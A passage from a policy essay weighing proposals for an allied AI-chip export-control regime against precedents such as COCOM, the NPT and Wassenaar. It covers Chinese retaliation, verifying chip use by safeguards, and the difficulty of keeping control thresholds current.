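China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it matters far more to their economies than the Warsaw Pact did to those of COCOM's members. The chairman of SK Hynix said "We won't be able to recover" when speaking about giving up the Chinese market.

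Wolf and Weinstein accept that fear of Chinese retaliation is legitimate, but argue that a coalition can soften the effects, as Lithuania's partners did when China punished it over Taiwan. But helping one small country is much easier than protecting several large economies from a shortage like that of rare earths in 2025. A chip regime would need practical protection against shortages, such as shared mineral stockpiles.

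Part of Lind and Mastanduno's comparison supports a shared regime. They count the lack of an institution like COCOM as one of today's disadvantages, because COCOM's decisions applied to all members at once. Separate talks with each ally have given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

Even without a formal regime, the United States is also pressing countries to choose between it and China. A draft American letter told 35 signatories of Pax Silica and a related statement that they could not also join China's AI framework, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). An ally that stays out of a regime may therefore face the same pressure with less say over the rules.

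A group is more likely to last if it controls only a few items that China cannot get elsewhere. The allies argue over DUV machines, for example, but not over the more advanced EUV ones. Belfield's short list and Ford's small membership fit this pattern better than Wolf and Weinstein's broad mandate. Belfield's agreement would also treat China less openly as an enemy, since any state could qualify by meeting the safeguards, though he expects the new agency to start without China.

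### What customers would get in return

The NPT offers customers access to civil nuclear technology in return for safeguards. The benefits of Wolf and Weinstein's proposal would go mainly to members, most of which would be suppliers. Ford's proposal would give cooperative outsiders easier access, but the suppliers could change the terms whenever they wanted. Only Belfield's proposal clearly offers customers chips in return for accepting safeguards.

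Safeguards on AI would be harder to design than safeguards on nuclear material. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a few kilograms are dangerous whoever holds them, whereas the same AI chips can run a hospital's software or help design a weapon. Belfield suggests sending coded challenges to random chips to check whether they are in use. An auditor could then detect a large undeclared training run without seeing a company's data, but would not learn the model's purpose. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power or to spread the work across many sites.

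A second problem is that states may be able to get chips on easier terms. When Belfield wrote, he could argue that his proposed agreement offered China a way to regain access. Chinese companies can now seek American licences to buy H200s without their government accepting any international safeguards on AI. Other states have little reason to admit inspectors if they can get chips by offering money, minerals or political support.

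Belfield also expects critics to make the same complaint they make about the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into those who may have a dangerous technology and those who may not. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, for example, might resent losing access to chips because their AI rules were too weak. He answers the general charge of hostility by saying that chip controls already exist and are likely to stay. That is a reasonable reply to someone who hopes for free trade in chips, but it does not show that the division is fair.

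The agreement would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the chip-producing states would have to follow the safeguards too. Customers would have good reason to doubt that these states would comply unless the agency could inspect the largest American data centres. The NSG's decision to waive its main condition for India when the United States wanted it to would give them another reason for doubt.

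### Keeping up with new chips

A supplier group would find it hard to keep its control list current because new models soon make advanced chips obsolete. Adding an entry to the Wassenaar list can take three years. If the best chips double in speed every two years, they will be about 2.8 times as fast (2^1.5) by the end of that period.

Even a single government struggles to update its controls fast enough. The United States took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used to sell the H800. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, said companies search endlessly for loopholes while the US government has shown it can do "one update per year". A supplier group would first have to agree on each change, and its members would then have to put it into national law. Wolf and Weinstein's standards would shorten the second step by giving governments the power to act quickly.

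Members could avoid some votes by agreeing on a formula. For example, they could control every chip with at least 30 per cent of the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip on sale. If the best chip had a TPP of 40,000, the limit would be 12,000. When a chip with a TPP of 80,000 appeared, the limit would rise to 24,000 without a new negotiation. This would fit the American policy that the Elcano Royal Institute calls a "moving gap", which lets China buy older chips as newer ones appear. A government that considers any chip above a fixed level dangerous would have reason to oppose the formula. Companies could also still design chips just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

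Controls based on the buyer or the destination go out of date more slowly than technical limits, so Ford's approach needs fewer updates. Members would still have to agree on which technologies to deny.

Majority voting would be faster than consensus, but it would again raise the question of sovereignty. Allies could outvote the United States on a security matter, and other countries could restrict ASML's sales against the Netherlands' wishes, which is the main Dutch objection to the MATCH Act.
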